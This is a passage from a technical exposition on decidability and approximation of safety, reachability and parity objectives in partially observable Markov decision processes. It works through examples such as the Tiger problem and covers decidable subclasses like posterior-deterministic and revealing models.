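| 3 | 0.929 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.222 |

The algorithm stops after three signals and places the risk between 0.222 and 0.347. With $\eta = 0.01$, it stops after five signals and places the risk between 0.247 and 0.257.

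### Why the bounds always meet

The algorithm stops for every finite POMDP because an agent cannot avoid harm for long without reaching a nearly safe belief. Suppose the model has $d$ states and the agent's belief is not nearly safe. The states with probability below $\eta/d$ have a total probability below $\eta$, so the remaining states have a total probability above $1-\eta$. These remaining states can't form a certainly safe set, because the belief would then be nearly safe. Every policy therefore has some chance of causing harm from them.

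This chance can't be arbitrarily small. Let $\nu$ be the smallest positive probability in the model's transition table. Bertrand and colleagues show that, under every policy, harm follows within $2^{d+1}$ steps with probability at least

$$\beta = (1-\eta)\,\min\left\{\nu, \frac{\eta}{d}\right\}^{2^{d+1}}$$

The same risk applies to an unfinished branch in every further block of $2^{d+1}$ steps. After $k$ blocks, the probability that the run is still unfinished is at most $(1-\beta)^k$. This tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so the gap between the bounds does too.

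Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists but don't bound its running time, and the bound we can derive from $\beta$ is enormous. For the machine above, which has four states including its start and broken states, $\beta$ is about $6 \times 10^{-49}$. With $\eta = 1/8$, the argument guarantees only that the algorithm stops within about $10^{50}$ steps, although it actually stops after three. In general, this bound on the depth grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, and the tree can grow exponentially with the depth.

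The argument also shows that an agent can have a positive probability of staying safe for ever only if the model contains states from which the agent can avoid harm with no risk. Without such a certainly safe set, no belief is ever nearly safe, and every policy eventually causes harm with probability 1. For example, a robot that has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fall at every step, whatever it does, has a safety value of 0, even though its risk over a million steps is only about 0.001. An engineer who believes that every real state carries some risk should ask about a fixed period instead.

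### Why the same method fails for the highest risk

The verifier's question depends on the highest risk, which is a reachability value. By the gap theorem, no algorithm can approximate this value for every POMDP, even coarsely. If the highest risk exceeds $\delta$, a search can confirm it, but no method can confirm every case in which it does not.

The algorithm for the lowest risk doesn't work for an agent that seeks harm, because that agent can wait. Bertrand and colleagues use a model in which the agent can either stay where it is or gamble once, reaching the target with probability 1/2, so the highest probability of reaching the target is 1/2. But the agent can stay put for any number of steps, leaving its branch unfinished, so an upper bound that counts unfinished branches as successes is 1 at every depth. An agent trying to avoid harm can't wait like this, because staying in a risky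 belief indefinitely would eventually cause harm.

If the agent sees the state, we can solve this problem by noticing that waiting leads back to the same state. In a POMDP, waiting may produce a new belief at every step, and an algorithm can't always tell whether those beliefs are bringing the agent closer to success.

The problem also arises in systems with several components, each of which sees only part of the system. Giro and D'Argenio prove in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* that when each component follows its own local policy, no algorithm can compute or approximate the highest probability that the system reaches a given set of states. Their proof translates a probabilistic automaton into such a system, so approximating this probability would also approximate the automaton's value, which no algorithm can do in general.

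When a system has several components, no algorithm can decide even whether some combination of local policies reaches the target with probability 1. Giro and D'Argenio (2009) proved this in *Partial Order Reduction for Probabilistic Systems Assuming Distributed Schedulers*, using Post's problem. An algorithm can decide this for a single agent, as Fijalkow and colleagues recall.

### Letting the adversary see the state

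A verifier can still get a valid upper bound on the highest risk by pretending that the adversary sees the state. Every policy that uses only observations is also available to an adversary who sees everything, since that adversary can ignore the extra information. Therefore

$$\sup_{\sigma \text{ using observations}} \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma \text{ using states}} \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{harm})$$

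The right-hand side is the reachability value of an ordinary MDP, which we can compute in polynomial time with a linear program. If it is below $\delta$, the answer to the verifier's question is yes. If it is $\delta$ or more, this does not settle the question for an adversary with limited observations.

General-purpose tools such as PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems, treat the choices in an MDP this way. Giro and D'Argenio call the results safe but overestimated, and give an example in which one man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. A policy based on the full state of the system can always make him guess correctly, so the upper bound on the probability of a correct guess is 1. But he can't see the coin, so the true probability is 1/2, whatever he does.

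The bound can be much looser. If the adversary has one chance to enter a hidden six-digit code, chosen at random, the true probability of success is one in a million. An adversary who sees the state can read the code and succeed with probability 1, so the bound is 1. Adding digits brings the true probability as close to 0 as we like without changing the bound.

The bound is useful when the protection doesn't depend on the adversary's ignorance. Suppose a lock allows three attempts, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of opening it by mechanical failure, no matter what the adversary does. Seeing the state doesn't help the adversary, so the bound equals the true risk of about 0.003. If the same lock could also be opened with a hidden code, the bound would be 1, because it assumes the adversary can see the full state, including the code.

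The same simplification can't show that an agent trying to avoid harm meets a safety target. An agent that sees the state can avoid harm at least as well as one that doesn't, so its lowest risk is a *lower* bound on the real agent's risk. For example, if the agent has to guess the coin and a wrong guess sets off an explosion, the lowest risk is 0 with full observation but 1/2 when the coin is hidden. The calculation can still show that a safety target is unattainable.

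### Revealing less to the adversary

Giving the adversary less information should tighten the upper bound on the highest risk. Fijalkow and colleagues mention a classical method, the fast informed bound, which we can interpret as revealing only the previous state at each step. If the man has to guess immediately after the toss, he learns only that the coin had not yet been tossed, and the bound falls to the correct value of 1/2. If he can wait one step before guessing, he learns from the previous state how the coin landed, and the bound is 1 again.

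We could delay the information by any fixed number of steps and still have an ordinary MDP, whose states record the last state revealed and everything the agent has done and observed since. The number of these states can grow exponentially with the delay. If the man has no deadline, he can always wait until the coin is revealed, so the bound is 1 for every fixed delay, even though the true probability is 1/2. With a deadline, a delay at least as long as the whole task gives the exact answer.

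For systems with several components, Giro and D'Argenio found another way to tighten the bound. Independent components can often act in different orders with the same effect, and partial order reduction removes some of these redundant orders. An ordinary MDP algorithm then analyses the smaller system. The upper bound is sometimes lower than before, because some of the removed choices may be ones that only an adversary with full information could exploit. It remains valid for policies that respect the limits on what the components can observe.

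These limits have to cover everything that might carry information. Giro and D'Argenio describe an attacker who tries to guess a secret coin but sees only two unrelated processes, A and B. Neither process can observe the coin, but a scheduler that observes the whole system decides which of them acts first. If it lets A go first after heads and B after tails, the attacker can read the coin from the order and always guess correctly, although every component has used only its own history. To prevent this, Giro and D'Argenio require the choice between A and B to be independent of anything hidden from both. This reduces the attacker's best chance to 1/2, but what such restricted policies can achieve remains undecidable in general.

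## Guarantees that hold with probability one

An algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether an agent can stay safe forever with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can do so for probability at least 0.99. The stricter requirement is easier to check because it depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. A policy that makes harm possible violates it, whether the chance of harm is one in two or one in a billion.

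An objective is almost-sure if a single policy achieves it with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a randomised scheduler, which should let every thread of a program make progress with probability 1. They also point out that the engineer doesn't have to choose a threshold or measure the transition probabilities precisely. The engineer only needs to know which transitions are possible. But a mistake about this can invalidate the guarantee, and if the model includes a harmful transition with probability $10^{-12}$, the analysis treats it the same as a likely one.

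### Safety on the graph of supports

For these questions, we can replace beliefs with belief supports. If the agent has support $U$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new support contains every state $s'$ such that $O(o \mid s',a) > 0$ and $T(s' \mid s,a) > 0$ for some $s$ in $U$. We can draw a graph with a node for each support and an arrow for each action and possible observation. The graph is finite but can be very large, because a model with $d$ states has $2^d - 1$ supports, which is about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40.

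To decide whether the agent can stay safe with probability 1, an algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Delete every support that contains a bad state.
2. Delete every support in which each action could lead, after some possible observation, to a deleted support.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.
4. Answer yes if the initial support remains.

If the algorithm does not delete the initial support, the agent always has an action that keeps it among the remaining supports, and choosing such actions makes harm impossible. Otherwise, every policy has a positive chance of causing harm within a bounded number of steps.

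The algorithm only needs to store the largest safe supports, because if the agent can stay safe from a support, it can also stay safe from any smaller support contained in it. Runtime filters called shields use the same safe supports to decide which actions to block.

An agent that can bring its risk arbitrarily close to 0 can also bring it to exactly 0. *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, 2009) proves this for blind agents. Suppose the agent starts in a known state of a model with $d$ states, and the smallest positive transition probability is $\nu$. If a plan can cause harm within $2^d$ steps, it does so with probability at least $\nu^{2^d}$. A plan with a lower risk therefore causes no harm during those steps. The support, which is the set of states the agent could be in, must repeat within that time. The agent can then stay safe forever by repeating the actions between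 the two occurrences, as in Giro's plans. With four states and $\nu = 1/3$, if some plan has a risk below $3^{-16}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, then a plan with no risk exists.

### Reaching a target with probability 1

Reachability needs a more elaborate algorithm, because the agent may reach the target without ever knowing it. We assume that the world stays in the target once it gets there. Suppose that at each step the world has a 1/2 chance of entering the target, and the agent sees nothing. The world reaches the target with probability 1, but the agent's support always contains the starting state as well. The algorithm therefore has to consider pairs $(s,U)$, where $s$ is the true state and $U$ is the agent's support.

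1. Begin with all supports.
2. In each remaining support, permit only the actions that lead to remaining supports whatever the agent observes.
3. Mark every pair $(s,U)$ in which $s$ is a target state. Then mark every pair from which some permitted action has a chance of leading to a marked pair, and continue until there are no new pairs to mark.
4. Delete every support $U$ that contains a state $s$ for which $(s,U)$ is unmarked. If this deletes anything, erase all marks and return to step 2.
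5. Answer yes if the initial support remains.

If the answer is yes, the agent can succeed by choosing at random among the permitted actions. The choice has to be random because an action that helps in one hidden state may be useless in another. Whatever the true state is, some series of actions and transitions leads to the target. The number of pairs limits the length of this series, so its probability is at least some fixed number $p > 0$. The agent never leaves the remaining supports, so it can keep trying. After $k$ tries, the probability that it hasn't reached the target is at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to 0.

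In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved that deciding almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Almost-sure safety is also EXPTIME-complete. Both problems take only polynomial time if the agent sees the state.

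The policies can also need exponentially large memories. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger give an example in which chance puts a blind agent into one of several hidden loops. The loops might have 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. A "tick" action moves the agent one state along its loop, and a second action leads to the target from the last state of a loop but to a dead end from any other state. To be certain of reaching the target, the agent must wait until it would be in a last state whichever loop it is in. This first happens after 30,030 ticks, so the agent must be able to count that far, although the model has only 44 states. Adding a loop of 17 states raises the number of ticks to 510,510.

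### Almost-sure and limit-sure success in the Tiger problem

Let the target be "the agent has opened the safe door", and suppose the agent sees how the game ends. As long as it only listens, its support consists of "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", because a growl on either side is possible in both cases. The algorithm first deletes the support in which the agent has lost. Opening a door from the two-state support might lead there, so step 2 forbids it. Listening is still permitted, but it never leads to the target, so the algorithm also deletes the two-state support and returns no.

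Success is still limit-sure, because the agent can bring its probability arbitrarily close to one by waiting for a longer lead. To get a lead of ten growls, it needs to listen only about 14 times on average. That lead is as good as certainty for most purposes, so we may learn little about how well an agent can do from knowing that it can't succeed almost surely.

Now suppose the agent can also look through a keyhole, which shows where the tiger is with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows nothing. The agent can now succeed almost surely by looking until it sees the tiger, then opening the other door. It is not certain to succeed within any fixed time, but the probability that it has seen nothing after 100 looks is less than 0.00003, and this probability tends to 0 as the number of looks grows.

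Supports aren't enough to decide whether success is limit-sure, as the game with checks and trials showed. No other method can decide this for every model, because for a blind agent it is the value 1 problem, which is undecidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that the problem remains undecidable when the agent is restricted to finite memory, but becomes decidable in models that sometimes reveal the exact state.

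### Success with positive probability

For reachability, it is easy to decide whether the agent has any chance of success. An algorithm can ignore the observations and look for a path of possible transitions from a starting state to the target. If there is one, an agent that chooses its actions at random has some chance of following it.

For safety, the agent needs a chance of avoiding harm forever. The machine described earlier starts out either sound or cracked, and eventually breaks with probability 1/4. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use a model with the same structure to show how the graph of supports can lead to a wrong conclusion. Until the machine breaks, the support contains both "sound" and "cracked", and at every step there is an arrow from this support to "broken". If we treated the supports as the states of an ordinary MDP, we would conclude that the machine breaks with probability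 1. This is wrong because a sound machine stays sound, even though the agent can't tell that it is sound.

The correct algorithm first finds every state from which the agent could certainly stay safe if it knew it was in that state. It then looks for a path to one of these states that avoids all bad states. The agent can try to follow this path and then act as if it had reached that state. There is some chance that it has, and in that case it stays safe forever. Deciding whether any policy has a positive probability of staying safe forever is also EXPTIME-complete.

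### Requirements on an endless run

Some tasks have no final goal. A patrolling robot, for example, should keep returning to its charging station. This is a Büchi objective, which requires the run to visit a given set of states infinitely often. A heating system may overshoot at first but should eventually keep the room within a given range for good. This is a coBüchi objective, which requires the run to spend only finitely many steps outside a given set of states.

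Parity objectives combine such requirements. Each state has a whole number called its priority, and a run succeeds if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, a lift should keep answering calls for as long as people keep calling it. States in which it answers a call have priority 0, those in which a new call arrives have priority 1, and all others have priority 2. A run then fails only if calls arrive infinitely often but the lift answers only finitely many of them. Parity objectives can express every ω-regular requirement, a class that covers the properties engineers commonly want to verify in systems that run forever.

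Baier, Bertrand and Größer showed in 2008 that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether an agent can achieve a Büchi objective with probability one, but that no algorithm can decide whether the agent can achieve it with positive probability. For coBüchi objectives, the positive-probability question is decidable and the probability-one question is undecidable.

The decidable cases need only small changes to the algorithms above. For an almost-sure Büchi objective, the agent again chooses at random among permitted actions. From every remaining support, it has at least a fixed positive chance of visiting the target within a bounded time, and after each visit it can start again. For a coBüchi objective with positive probability, the agent needs a positive chance of reaching a state from which it could stay safe forever. Bad states on the way don't matter, because the agent visits them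 only finitely often.

In the undecidable cases, the agent may have to become more and more careful. One example is the earlier task that the agent must repeat forever, where a single failure is final. Completing the task infinitely often is a Büchi objective, and the agent has a positive chance of achieving it exactly when the task has value 1.

The task becomes a coBüchi objective if each failure causes one visit to a bad state, after which the agent tries again. If the task has value 1, the agent can keep its probability of failure to at most 0.1 on the first attempt, 0.01 on the second, 0.001 on the third, and so on. It then fails at most 0.112 times on average over the endless run, so with probability 1 it fails only finitely often. If the value is below 1, the chance of failure on every attempt is at least some fixed positive amount, and an agent that keeps trying fails infinitely often.

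To stop the agent from avoiding failure by never finishing an attempt, we add a hidden coin toss at the start that decides whether it faces this task or a different process. The other process starts in a bad state and moves to a permanently good one with probability 1/2 whenever the agent finishes an attempt. To succeed with probability 1, the agent must now finish infinitely many attempts and fail in only finitely many. It can do this exactly when the task has value 1, so the almost-sure coBüchi question is undecidable.

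### Not knowing where the run has settled

A finite-state controller turns a POMDP into a finite random process over combinations of state and memory. With probability 1, this process eventually enters a recurring set of combinations, which it never leaves and in which it visits every combination infinitely often. A Büchi objective requires this set to include a target state, and a coBüchi objective requires it to include no bad state. But the agent may never find out which recurring set it has entered, and its belief support may not help it choose an action.

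Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol illustrate this with six states that all look alike. The agent starts in one of them at random and should visit $Y$ and $Y'$ only finitely often.

| State | After action $a$ | After action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $X'$ | $Y$ |
| $X'$ | $Y'$ | $X$ |
| $Z$ | $Y$ | $Z'$ |
| $Z'$ | $Z$ | $Y'$ |
| $Y$ | $X$ or $Z$, each with probability 1/2 | the same |
| $Y'$ | $X'$ or $Z'$, each with probability 1/2 | the same |

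The support contains all six states at every step, so an agent that relies on it alone can only play $a$ every time, play $b$ every time, or mix them at random in fixed proportions. In each case it visits $Y$ and $Y'$ infinitely often. An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ succeeds with probability 1. It eventually moves back and forth either between $X$ and $X'$ or between $Z$ and $Z'$, though it never learns which. To alternate, the agent needs one bit of memory, which the support doesn't provide, to track which action comes next.

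### Restricting the agent to finite memory

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol proved that an algorithm can decide both the almost-sure and the positive-probability question for every parity objective if only finite-state controllers are allowed. The algorithm takes time exponential in the product of the number of states and the number of priorities.

The proof shows how to shrink any successful controller, however large. For each memory value and state, it records whether the process has already settled if the world is in that state, and which sets of priorities might then occur infinitely often. The smaller controller stores only these records and the support. Where several of the original controller's memory values have the same records, the new controller chooses at random among all the actions the original could have taken with those values. This adds new runs, but they settle in parts with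 the same priorities as before. A controller for a model with $d$ states and $k$ priorities therefore needs at most $2^{3kd}$ memory values. With ten states and two priorities, this is $2^{60}$, about $10^{18}$.

Trying every controller up to that size would take far too long, so the algorithm adds the records to the model and lets the agent choose them, but sends it to a dead end if they are inconsistent. The problem then reduces to almost-sure safety and reachability, since the agent only has to avoid the dead end and reach a point where the records correctly show that it has settled among good states.

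A version of the Tiger problem shows what we lose by excluding infinite memory. The game restarts after each door is opened, and the agent must keep opening doors forever but open the tiger's door only finitely often. This is a parity objective, with priority 1 for opening the tiger's door, 2 for opening the safe door and 3 for everything else. An agent with unlimited memory can wait in the nth game until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by n. Its expected total number of mistakes over the endless run is then less than 0.19, so it succeeds with probability 1.

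A finite-state controller can't count arbitrarily large leads. If it keeps opening doors, each one carries at least some fixed risk, so it makes infinitely many mistakes and succeeds with probability 0. But a controller with 21 memory values can wait for a lead of ten every time and open the wrong door only about once in 34 million games. The finite-memory algorithm correctly returns "no", even though this simple controller would be good enough for almost any real use.

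Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol argue that only finite-state controllers matter in practice, since nobody can build any other kind. This is a good reason to restrict a planner to finite memory. A verifier can also reasonably assume that adversaries have finite memory, because the algorithm covers any finite amount. But even if no such adversary can succeed with probability 1, one may still have a high probability of success.

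Limiting the agent to finite memory also matters when it must achieve the highest possible average reward with probability 1. As we saw, an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state controller can do this, but *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* proves that the question is undecidable with infinite memory. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. To average 1, a finite-state controller must eventually earn 1 at every step, much as for a coBüchi objective. An agent with infinite memory can keep earning less than 1 at some steps, provided those steps become rare enough. For example, if it earns 0 only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1 at all others, its average still tends to 1.

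For the other objectives, the table shows whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable policy exists. "Any policy" includes policies with infinite memory.

| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite memory | Arbitrarily close to 1 | Positive probability, any policy | Positive probability, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reachability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
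| Büchi (infinitely often) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| coBüchi (eventually for ever) | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Parity | no | yes | no | no | yes |

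## Classes of problems in which planning is decidable

The undecidability proofs all use models in which the hidden state keeps changing at random without any signal to the agent. In the game with checks and trials, an agent told that it was in the winning branch would be unsure again after one more trial, because the game might have gone back to the start without any sign. In such a model, the agent has to weigh weak evidence from ever longer histories, and the proofs encode a program's run in that evidence. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the failure of methods based on belief supports to information loss that accumulates over time.

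A small change to the Tiger problem shows how a model can lose information. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each growl. Earlier growls then become less informative, and the agent's confidence in either location never rises above about 0.977, however many growls in a row agree. The highest probability of finding the safe door therefore falls from 1 to about 0.977. We can still calculate this value by hand, so a model that loses information isn't necessarily hard to solve. But no general algorithm can handle all such models, so researchers have looked for classes in which the loss is limited.

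### Actions with fixed results

A POMDP is deterministic if every transition and observation probability is 0 or 1, so the only uncertainty is about the starting state. The lock with a hidden six-digit code is an example, because the code never changes and the lock responds to each attempt in a fixed way. The Tiger problem isn't deterministic, because the growl can come from the wrong side.

In a deterministic model, each history either rules out a possible starting state or carries it to exactly one state. A belief therefore depends only on what has happened to each starting state, and with $d$ states there are at most $(d+1)^d$ possible beliefs. As Fijalkow and colleagues note, the belief MDP is then finite, though exponentially large, and an algorithm can compute the reachability value exactly. For an adversary with three attempts at the lock, the algorithm returns three in a million,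 whereas the earlier bound was 1. The belief MDP can be large even when the model is small, as with the hidden loops in the previous section, where 44 states produce more than 30,000 beliefs.

We can check whether a problem belongs to this class by reading through its probabilities. Few problems involving physical sensors qualify, but puzzles, digital locks and software with an unknown initial configuration often do.

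Quasi-deterministic POMDPs keep the fixed transitions but allow noisy observations. The episodic Tiger problem belongs to this class, but a problem in which a robot's wheels sometimes slip does not. Noisy observations can produce infinitely many beliefs, so the finite calculation no longer works. An algorithm can still approximate the reachability value, because every quasi-deterministic POMDP belongs to the larger posterior-deterministic class described below.

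### One of several fixed worlds

In a multiple-environment MDP, the agent acts in one of several MDPs that have the same states and actions. It sees the current state but doesn't know which MDP it is in. Conservation biologists use these models when they have several theories of how a species responds to intervention, and medical researchers use them when they are unsure of a model's parameters.

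*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with a deck of cards from which one card is missing. The agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it names the missing card. Success is almost-sure, because the agent can keep looking until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average, and then name the remaining one. If the deck instead has a second copy of one card and the agent must name the duplicate, it can only name the card it has seen most often. A longer search makes a mistake less likely but never impossible, so success is limit-sure. In both cases, the deck must stay the same throughout. If a dealer secretly changed which card was missing from time to time, the game would fall outside the class.

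Most research on this model looks for a policy that does well in every environment, without assigning probabilities to the environments, which makes the problem different from planning in a POMDP. Suppose a coin shows heads in one environment and tails in the other, and the agent has one guess. Any fixed guess fails in one of the environments, but a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2 in both. In a POMDP, choosing at random never helps the agent.

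The table lists the computational complexity of three questions about the worst environment, for parity objectives. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

| Question | Two environments | Any number of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
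| Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| What is the best probability, approximately? | doubly exponential memory; at least NP-hard | doubly exponential memory |

All three are decidable because the environment never changes, so evidence about it never goes out of date. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) considers parts of the model where the agent can stay as long as it likes, whichever of two environments it is in. If some action there has different transition probabilities in the two environments, the agent can repeat it and count the results to identify its environment with any desired level of confidence.

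A model built by listing the possible environments automatically belongs to this class, but the true environment may not be on the list, or may change. A doctor might have five models of how patients respond to a drug and meet a patient who fits none of them, or whose response changes with age.

### Once known, always known

If the agent has a prior probability for each environment, the model becomes a POMDP in which part of the state is hidden but never changes. Fijalkow and colleagues generalised this idea in 2026. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if, for every state $s$, action $a$ and observation $o$, there is at most one state $s'$ with

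$$T(s' \mid s,a)\,O(o \mid s',a) > 0$$

The next state can still be random, but an agent that knows the current state must be able to identify the next one from the observation it receives. Once the agent knows the state, it can therefore track it exactly from then on.

Suppose a robot doesn't know how much charge its battery holds. Its attempts to climb a ramp sometimes fail at random, and it can see whether each one succeeded. A successful climb uses exactly one unit of charge, and a failed climb uses none. This model is posterior-deterministic, even though its transitions are random and the hidden charge changes. If a successful climb used one or two units at random, and the robot couldn't tell which, the model would not be posterior-deterministic. The model with the tiger that switches doors isn't either, for the same reason.

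In this class, the belief support (the set of states the agent could be in) never grows, because each state in it has at most one possible successor given the action and the observation. In a general POMDP, a random transition that the observation does not reveal can turn one possible state into two.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to within any permitted error. A verifier can therefore compute upper bounds that converge to the true value of an adversary's highest risk. No method provides such bounds for POMDPs in general. The algorithm runs in triply exponential time, though nobody has shown that this much time is necessary. The theorem does not cover parity objectives, which they leave for later work.

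We can check whether a problem belongs to this class by looking for a state, action and observation with two possible successors. If there is one, the problem is outside the class. Sensor noise alone doesn't exclude a problem, so membership depends less on the sensors than on how the world changes. The condition is plausible when the unknown is a fixed fact, such as a patient's type of disease. It fails for a drone in gusty wind, whose position changes a little at random between readings, unless the readings are exact.

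### Learn the state or run out of beliefs

The search tree used to find the lowest risk isn't enough here, because the agent can wait. In the Tiger problem, it can listen forever without ruling out either door, so the lower and upper bounds never meet. Guessing the starting state and solving an ordinary MDP for it doesn't work either, because later observations carry information about the start and the best action depends on the whole belief.

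Fijalkow and colleagues look for regions of belief supports, each with a set of permitted actions. By using only these actions, the agent can stay in the region forever and get from any support in it to any other. All the supports in a region have the same size, because a support that shrank could never grow back. So while the agent stays in the region, it never rules anything out completely.

In the first, some permitted actions produce observations with different probabilities depending on the true state. The Tiger problem has such a region, in which the agent listens and the support is always "left or right". The agent can choose at random among the permitted actions until it is almost certain which group of indistinguishable states it is in. It has no deadline, so it loses nothing by waiting. Its value is therefore the same as if it were told the group immediately, and the algorithm can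 solve each group separately and average the values, weighted by the current belief. For the Tiger problem, this gives $\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times 1 = 1$.

The proof that the agent learns uses the ratio of its beliefs in two distinguishable starting states. Each observation multiplies this ratio by one of finitely many factors, because the model is finite. An agent that acts at random keeps receiving observations whose factor isn't 1, so the ratio can't converge to a positive number. But each belief converges with probability 1 by the martingale convergence theorem, because its expected next value equals its present value. The belief in at least one of the two states must therefore tend to 0.

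In the second kind of region, each observation has the same probability in every state the agent might be in, so the agent learns nothing by staying. Suppose a coin is under the left cup with probability 0.3 and under the right cup with probability 0.7. The agent can swap the cups as often as it likes, but it can lift only the left one, and only once. Swapping the cups only swaps the two probabilities. In general, staying in such a region only rearranges the same probabilities among the states, and there are finitely many arrangements. The algorithm lists all the resulting beliefs and all the actions that leave the region, and picks the best combination. Here the agent should swap once and then lift the left cup, for a value of 0.7.

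Outside these regions, the algorithm explores the tree in the ordinary way, except that it drops any state whose probability falls below $\theta = \varepsilon/(2d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. It needs this rule because a state's probability can keep shrinking without ever reaching 0. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that a sound machine passes every test while a faulty one passes half the time. After nine passes, the agent's belief that the machine is faulty is 1/513. With four states and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.0025, so the algorithm drops "faulty" after the ninth pass. Since supports never grow, the algorithm can drop states at most $d$ times on any branch, and the total error is at most $\varepsilon/2$. In a general POMDP, silent transitions could keep adding unlikely states, and the errors would have no such limit.

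The guaranteed running time is far longer than small examples need. For the episodic Tiger problem with an error of 0.01, the general formula requires a tree nearly $10^{123}$ levels deep, but the rules above reach the exact answer after three levels.

### Models that reveal the state from time to time

Losing information is also less harmful if the agent regularly regains it. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. Their main example is a system that has a small chance of resetting at each step and signals when it does. The episodic Tiger problem isn't weakly revealing, because an agent that only listens never becomes certain of the state.

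When the support contains a single state, the agent learns as much from it as from the full belief. This makes the graph of supports more reliable. Belly and colleagues prove that if some strategy achieves a parity objective with probability 1 in a suitable version of the graph, then some strategy also does so in the weakly revealing POMDP. But the agent may wait a long time between revelations. They describe models with $n+2$ states in which no revelation can occur for the first $2^n - 2$ steps, or 1,022 steps for a model with 12 states.

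Weak revelation doesn't help with approximating the reachability value. Any probabilistic automaton can be changed so that each letter has a 1/2 chance of visibly resetting it to its start state and otherwise works as before. An added "end" action leads to the target if the automaton is in an accepting state and to a visible dead end otherwise. The agent can choose a word $w$ and start it again whenever a reset interrupts it. It eventually gets through the whole word and then succeeds with probability $A(w)$, the probability that the original automaton accepts $w$. The reachability value therefore equals the value of the original automaton, which no algorithm can approximate.

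The same construction shows that the exact algorithm for weakly revealing models can cover only some parity objectives. In a version where the game restarts visibly after each "end", the agent must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often. It can do this with probability 1 exactly when the original automaton has value 1, which no algorithm can decide.

Strongly revealing POMDPs satisfy a stricter condition. Whenever the world enters a state, the agent must have a positive chance of receiving a signal that occurs in no other state. Visible resets aren't enough, because they reveal only the start state.

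This condition removes the jump at $x = 1/2$ in the game with checks and trials. Suppose the game announces its current position with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent can play "trial" until it hears an announcement. If the position is the start, the agent plays "check" to toss the coin. In the winning branch, it plays "check" and wins, and in the losing branch, it keeps playing "trial" until it gets out. The agent now wins with probability 1 for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1.

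For this class, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether the agent can achieve a parity objective with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues proved that an algorithm can also approximate the best probability of success in exponential time. They found that there is always a policy that attains this probability, so limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide.

Their proof starts with the probability that the agent reaches a target state and knows that it has done so. They call an action reliable in a given belief if taking it doesn't reduce the best achievable value of this probability. An agent that chooses at random among reliable actions doesn't reduce this value either, and within a bounded number of steps it has at least some fixed positive chance of learning that it is in a target state or in one from which success is impossible. The probability that the outcome is still open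 therefore shrinks towards 0, so a long enough finite horizon gives a good approximation. The algorithm solves this finite-horizon problem for a finite selection of beliefs. For parity objectives, the target consists of the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1.

We can check strong revelation by reading the transition and observation probabilities. An algorithm can also check weak revelation, though this takes more work. A model fails weak revelation exactly when some policy has a positive chance of producing single-state supports only finitely often. If we record the current support as part of the state, this is a coBüchi question about positive probability, which we listed as decidable in the previous section.

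Real sensors rarely meet the strong condition exactly, because the announcement of the state must never be wrong and the agent must have some chance of receiving it in every state. A barcode on a charging station comes close at that one location, but a camera that confuses two corridors once in a million readings doesn't satisfy the condition. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice but leave the question to later work.

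They also suggest assuming revelation for any POMDP. The algorithm can then be run on every model, but its answers are optimistic. For example, at $x = 1/2$, the game with checks and trials has value 1 with announcements, however rare, and 1/2 without them. That optimism might be acceptable for planning, but a safety argument would require evidence that the announcements happen.

### Agents that see nothing

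Some restrictions make problems decidable even for a blind agent. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2015), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, study an algorithm that looks for words with acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. It starts with a graph for each letter that shows which states can follow which. Joining two graphs gives the effect of playing one word after another. If joining a graph to itself leaves it unchanged, the algorithm can also find the effect of repeating the word very many times, by deleting every arrow into a state that the process would eventually leave for good. If it finds a graph whose arrows from the start state lead only to accepting states, the automaton has value 1.

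For example, suppose a letter moves the automaton from its start state to a permanent accepting state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Repetition removes the arrow from the start state to itself, leaving only the arrow to the accepting state.

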